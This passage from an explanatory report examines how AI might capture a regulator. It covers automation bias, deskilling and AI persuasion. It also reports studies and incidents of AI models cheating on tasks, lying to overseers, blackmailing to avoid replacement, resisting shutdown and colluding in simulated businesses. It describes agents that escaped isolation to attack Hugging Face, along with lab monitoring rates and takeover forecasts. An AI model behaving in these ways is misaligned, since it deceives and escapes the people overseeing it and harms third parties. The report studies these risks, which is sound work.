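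Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases and were reluctant to accept suggestions, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert, though they could still have trusted both too much.

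Part of the difference may be due to when people saw the AI's advice. The cadets and pathologists formed their own view first, while the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they read the images. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

Deciding before hearing the advice gives less protection against an adviser that can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. For some participants, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. If they learned the correct answer after each one, the chatbot changed their minds on the fifth question only 21 per cent of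 the time, compared with 67 per cent for a chatbot that had always been right. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, which was not significantly less often than the one that had always been right.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but this makes the experiment more relevant to a somewhat smarter AI, since people would consult it mainly about things they couldn't work out themselves. Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the chatbot started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A supervisor who wrongly closes an investigation on an AI's advice may never see evidence that the advice was wrong.

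An adviser can also be slanted without making obvious errors. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 Democrats and Republicans divide up a city's budget as if they were its mayor. The participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. Those given a slanted chatbot moved their budgets toward its leaning, even when it was the opposite of their own. This is a small-scale version of regulatory capture, because the participants kept all the formal authority while the chatbot steered their decisions. The researchers created the slant here, but one that came from the AI's own aims would have the same effect.

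Numerical advice can bias people's decisions, as verbal advice can. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions about defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Most of these experiments measure only whether people follow bad advice. People may also overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, which is how the Office missed the overcharging of older homeowners. The evidence on this second kind of error is older and comes from aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors in around 55 per cent of the scenarios where they had the information to catch the fault.

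### Whether a human reviewer helps

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and obliges providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness may not achieve much, because a supervisor who knows about the bias can still have many actions to approve in little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labelling work. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

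*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and didn't reliably beat GPT-4 working alone. Another randomised trial, from 2026, had a similar result. If the doctor adds nothing to the average score, a hospital has an obvious reason to save the doctor's time, which is how the loop of bypassed human judgment begins. But the average score is a poor measure of an overseer, whose job is to catch rare failures that may barely affect it.

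The overseer has to do better than the system on the rare occasions when it fails badly, and the evidence on this is also discouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

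*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, and can increase it otherwise. People can easily check an explanation that points to a clause in an insurance contract, but not one that summarises four thousand consultation responses.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested two interfaces on 290 people. Some used a system that recommended an answer, and others used one designed to help them weigh hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide, and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. If the same thing happened at the Office, its results could look unchanged while its supervisors required less evidence. Other studies suggest that expertise does help. In the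 mammogram experiment, the most experienced readers resisted best. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, those with more training had roughly a tenth of the odds of automation bias.

There is much less evidence from everyday work. *Fault Lines* (2026) draws on interviews with people in the British public sector, one of whom described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary's content was completely different from the original's, and the social worker caught this only by reading it through. The client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. This case shows that human review can work, but not how often it does, because interviewees can't describe mistakes that nobody caught.

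A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers more systematic reassurance. Some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of other doctors, which suggests that they didn't simply copy the assessment. They may have used it with care, ignored it, or agreed with it anyway. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

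### Does the skill fade?

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021, which the doctors then used on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

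The drop in detection may have causes other than lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, which tends to happen by chance alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding a contested first signal and notes that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly.

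In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the AI, which is less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of such systems by comparing them with doctors whom the AI had already made worse. But something else about those months, such as the different patients or the busier schedule, could equally have lowered detection in all examinations, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

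Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill after nearly three decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. That would be a problem of effort, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish reduced effort from lost ability.

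*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before, 31.5 per cent during and 30.0 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and experienced ones did about the same throughout. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

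The Norwegian study can't rule out deskilling either. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also judged polyp size by eye, and some of the inexperienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase. An observational study by Okumura and colleagues is consistent with the Norwegian result. It followed doctors for three years and found no decline in unassisted detection, which an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a reassuring signal. Together, the colonoscopy studies are weak evidence that experts lose their skill, and a poor basis for the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues derived from one of them.

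The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version with safeguards, which gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. The ordinary version raised marks during practice by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. The tutor version's safeguards removed most of this harm.

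*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Participants worked through a set of problems with or without GPT-5, then all attempted three more without help.

| Task | Participants analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
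| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The fractions result in the first row probably overstates the effect, because the researchers' exclusion criteria removed more weak participants from the group without AI. When they fixed this, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although the difference wasn't significant in the improved fractions experiment.

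In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and paid them the same however many problems they solved. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the participants had more likely missed some practice and lost some patience.

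At the Retail Finance Office, the risk would therefore lie mainly with the new recruits, who would be in the same position as Bastani's students. Whether they learned the job would depend on whether the system gave them hints or answers.

### Changing people's minds

The largest experiments concern politics. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement does (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). About a third of the effect remained a month later. A chatbot had a larger effect on a less partisan question, raising support for legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts by nearly 15 points among sceptics, according to PsyPost. Technical regulation may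 be closer to the psychedelics case, because few people hold firm views on questions such as how insurers should test their software.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran conversations between 19 AI models and 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and compared the effect of several changes:

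| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Making a model bigger made it more persuasive, but changing how its developers trained it after the initial stage helped more. With software that chose among its possible replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a standard version of GPT-4o. Somebody who wanted a persuasive adviser therefore wouldn't have to wait for a more intelligent AI, because training for persuasion can already achieve much of the same effect. These results don't fully separate ability from training, since the newer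 GPT-4o may also have been better at other things.

The more persuasive models made more claims that a reader could check, and this explained 44 per cent of the variation in their persuasive effect. The claims also became less reliable. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims didn't seem to cause the extra persuasion, since an instruction to use made-up information produced more of them without making the model more persuasive.

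*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Eight hours of coaching with the same AI narrowed the gap only slightly.

But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its advantage over the coached, world-class debaters disappeared.

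Like the fossil-fuel record, this suggests that influence doesn't depend on being smarter. But speed matters less in written submissions, because an insurer's lawyers have weeks to respond to a consultation and can write as much as they like. Speed should help most where an official talks to the system all day, as the Office's supervisors do.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a charitable donation after talking to an AI, another person, or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were the same in all three groups. By contrast, the AI that beat the debaters raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The most likely explanation is that the canvassing AI was trying to raise money,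 whereas the AI in Maier and colleagues' study was giving advice. If so, being liked and trusted gives an AI the opportunity to influence people, but somebody or something still has to supply its aim.

AI advice can also make people's choices more alike without anyone intending it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision and found that, on average, their choices became more alike, even though chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to might be expected to push choices further apart. This fits the concern that supervisors who all use one system would come to think alike, which could happen even if the system had no slant of its own.

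### From volunteers to a regulator

None of these experiments followed public officials through months or years of slanted advice. The volunteers had little at stake, and most of them never met their adviser again. In Lin's experiments, as Nature Asia (2025) emphasises, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An official at a regulator may be harder to persuade, since a bad decision can be challenged in court or reported in the newspapers. But the official might also be easier to persuade, because the system is there to help, is usually right, and can make the same case again next week. If they talk every day, it matters less that the effect fades by two-thirds in a month.

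Regulators also hear from people who disagree. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how much hearing disagreement helps, in experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. People who read a debate between two copies of the same AI, each arguing for a different answer, went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. Those who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't improve. This is the best experimental evidence that rivals and critics protect a decision-maker, and it suggests that even a second copy of the same system can help if its job is to argue the other side.

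The protection is limited, since 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. When people with similar starting beliefs deliberated together, those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect. Debates mostly didn't help weaker AI judges and made some less accurate, so the Office couldn't safely use a cheaper model as the judge. A debate also needs an opponent, and people who lose out but are scattered, such as the older homeowners, may have nobody to argue for them.

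Timely feedback made the largest difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and it may be what regulators lack most. A doctor might learn of a missed adenoma years later, but a supervisor might never learn that a rule they approved was weak. The Office could create its own feedback by planting known errors in the prepared actions and counting how many its supervisors caught. It would need many errors, since a single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too imprecise to detect the modest decline in the example that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* calculates. One supervisor who received a planted error each workday would take about five months to see 100, but the Office still has 180 supervisors, who together could review that many in a day.

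## Tests of whether AI systems seek influence or mislead those who check them

Planting errors would test the Retail Finance Office's supervisors, but it wouldn't show whether the AI system was making errors on purpose. Capture by AI requires a system to pursue some aim consistently for years against its overseers' wishes. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this requirement separately, in sessions lasting minutes or days.

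### Cheating on tasks

An AI system cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a good score without doing what the task was for. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and tampered with the game in 88 per cent of runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36 per cent.

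The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work and reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

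| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
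| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, since some of the most capable models cheated least and Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The exact ranking near the top means little, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

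Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, could matter to an organisation that delegates a lot. The Office's 180 supervisors each receive sixty prepared actions a day, or 10,800 in total. If this work gave the system as much reason to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios do, that rate would mean about 86 cheats a day. Ordinary casework probably gives it less reason to cheat, but the measured rate may also be too low, because a test can count only the cheating it detects.

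Cheating is more common in cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of its evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some violations. AISI didn't ask any model to cheat, but all of them tried, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

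Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

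### Misleading the people in charge

A system that cheats is much easier to manage if it reports honestly what it did. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within its authorised task and how well it reported its own actions.

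Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Lying is a bigger problem in a system that does more by itself, because its overseers depend more on its own account of what it did. A supervisor at the Office who approves sixty actions a day reads little besides that account.

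The episode also shows that a developer can catch such a model and give up a launch because of it. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test. But newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in simulations with its usual safety filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

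Training can reduce deception, at least on tests. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action before it acted. The share of test runs in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

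Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in a version from before July 2026, lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users. An AI classifier rated the harm negligible or minor in 79 per cent of them. The most common complaint was overeagerness, and only 15 reports involved a hidden backdoor. People post what annoys or alarms them, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

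### Resisting replacement

To gain control gradually, a system would also have to keep its position. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email to test whether they would try to keep theirs. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that it was going to be replaced by an executive who was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

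The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, whereas a real employee could have complained to a manager or looked for another job. The secret was also so convenient that a model might have assumed the story called for blackmail. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was simply acting out an obvious fiction, though a model's statements about what it believes are weak evidence.

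Palisade Research warned models partway through simple math problems that their computer was about to shut down. In its first report, in 2025, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told models plainly that shutting down took priority over finishing the task, and the interference stopped. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the models and that the models weren't trying to preserve themselves. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

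All these models are more than a year old. Their behaviour is also cruder than the scenario requires, because the Office's system never had to resist removal.

### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model agreed prices with competitors run by other AI models, promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay, and lied to suppliers to get better terms. Andon Labs noticed signs that the model had recognised that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's system card for the model reports a similar result from a different test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

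An older experiment more closely resembles a firm misleading its regulator. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company under pressure to make money. GPT-4 traded on an inside tip, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

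In each of these simulations, people set the aim of making a profit, so the results are better evidence that companies could capture regulators than that AI could. For example, an insurer could tell its system to keep compliance costs down, and the system might mislead the Office without being told to.

### Would copies act as one party?

An AI system that influenced a whole regulator would probably consist of many copies. An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about how copies behave together. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies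 of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents cooperated well. More than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Some coordinated others. Several gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help only other agents, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. One agent whose budget was running low gave its notes to a copy that had the same task and a larger budget. Handovers like this matter for slow capture because they can let a project outlast the agent that started it.

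However, the agents did not always act together. They overwrote each other's work, mistook one another's identities and argued. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none did. Another judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They all had the same kind of task, often an impossible one, and a trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the rest. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had received some training in working with other agents. By contrast, a copy working for the Office and a copy working for an insurer would have opposing instructions. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of one model argued against each other well enough to help human judges.

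Copies could still act as a bloc without agreeing to anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the Office's copies read one another's case notes, one bad shortcut could spread through the whole caseload, and correcting the original case might not stop it.

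### A lasting aim or a high score

Some researchers expect a model that cheats on small tasks to cause worse trouble when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) takes its title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, from this view. Some experiments support it. In 2025, Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and found that it then sabotaged code for safety research in 12 per cent of attempts, though nobody had trained it to do so. Faisal reports that further Anthropic research in August 2026 also found that cheating in training led to more serious misconduct. Vaid's agents continued to cheat when given a new problem. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

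But when researchers in Anthropic's 2025 experiment told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, yet most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The wider misconduct seems to have come partly from what the model learned about what kind of system it was, and developers can change what it learns.

The July incident fits narrow reward-seeking better than a wish for power. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed an interest in how the test would score them, while 21 mentioned helping the group. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Many knew the attack was outside their task, but they apparently had no plan for what to do after passing the test.

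Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover when compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and that the group could then gain control as people handed over more of the company's work. This resembles the scenario's first claim, but with a misaligned system added. The estimate is a personal impression, and the later steps require agents that deliberately deceive people for a long time. Cotra agrees that the agents in this incident weren't really trying to do that. One reader replied that they may just have been trying very hard to complete the task.

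Narrow reward-seeking explains most of the evidence so far, but a system that cares only about its score could still weaken oversight without any interest in power. At the Office, supervisors and performance targets determine the score, so the system has a reason to influence both, much as Christiano's first story predicts. It would be poorly suited to long-term scheming, because it would have little reason to accept a bad score this year in return for a softer rule in five years.

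Researchers could test for that difference by offering a model a choice between a higher score now and more influence over later decisions that nobody will score. A reward-seeker should take the score, while a system with a lasting aim should sometimes give it up, across unrelated settings and even after its memory has been wiped. The test would work only if the model didn't recognise it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

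Regulators could check whether a system's decisions in real work consistently lean one way. Suppose outside experts reviewed 100 borderline decisions that the Office's system had made about how closely to inspect AI products. Shortcuts taken to save effort should favour whichever answer was easier in each case. If each decision were equally likely to go either way, 65 or more would favour less inspection only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Such a result would show that the system leaned towards less inspection, but not why.

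Someone also has to read the records, and METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one.

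## How much companies and governments have already handed over

AI companies now use AI to check most of their own agents' work, as METR's investigators did with the transcripts, and have published some of the most detailed figures on delegation. Elsewhere, surveys mostly measure whether people use AI at all, rather than how much they delegate to it. A supervisor at the Retail Finance Office who asks for a summary of a bank's returns is using AI. A supervisor who investigates the bank because the system recommended it is relying on AI advice. If the system opens the investigation and nobody reviews it, the system has made the decision. The scenario depends on reliance and unreviewed decisions, which are much harder to count than use.

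### Inside an AI company

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides the delegation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The companies have handed over more of the work itself than of the reviewing or decision-making. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in November 2026. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human research work.

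The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much it controls. For decades, programs called compilers have written nearly all the instructions that computers run, by translating what programmers type, but compilers don't control software companies. Anthropic has therefore tried to measure how much of the work Claude leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude looked into how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it from no involvement to full autonomy.

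Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The grader was a Claude model, which may misjudge how much of the work Claude does. The rise is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it, because a task counts in full even if it moves only from just below the threshold for "leads" to just above it.

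People still approve the work that Claude leads, so the rise doesn't show that companies are handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments. Pistillo and colleagues take it as a sign that they are, but their own review of the evidence finds that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handover. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to release a model. People can delegate a high share of tasks and keep firm control of goals, but they need some way to check that the work is sound.

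Organisations that delegate some work to AI have a strong incentive to delegate more. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do any part of it almost instantly. Handing over the first 50 hours doubles the speed. Once people have handed over 90, handing over another five doubles it again, by cutting the remaining time from ten hours to five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Pistillo and colleagues use it to explain why removing each remaining human step brings a larger speedup than the last. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. A manager who sees that figure has an obvious reason to remove the person, and can do it one step at a time.

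So far the speedup is much smaller than this arithmetic would allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its main estimate, as reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to a summary by the website Globaia, AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers, and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

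### Who reads the flagged transcripts

Companies have gone further in delegating review to AI than in delegating decisions. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened each action before the agent could take it, and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions that month, which implies over 21,000 blocked actions.

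Other monitors check the records afterwards. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read at most one transcript in a million. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts went to a person.

These tiny fractions are less alarming than they look. Banks don't have staff read every card payment either, and the 50 transcripts are the ones the monitors ranked as most urgent. How much the monitors miss, and whether people catch it, is more important. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in agents' records to test both companies' monitors. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. US airport authorities routinely test security screeners by projecting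 images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays and counting how many they spot.

Human review can also be accurate and still come too late. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent found an unapproved way to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, long enough for an agent to do a lot of work. Somebody did stop it, which is good evidence that people at OpenAI still had final control in that case.

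Anthropic is considering whether to reserve certain decisions for people as AI does more of the research, but it hasn't said which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decisions people still make are reserved for them permanently or only for now. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI will become able to develop its own successors without people.

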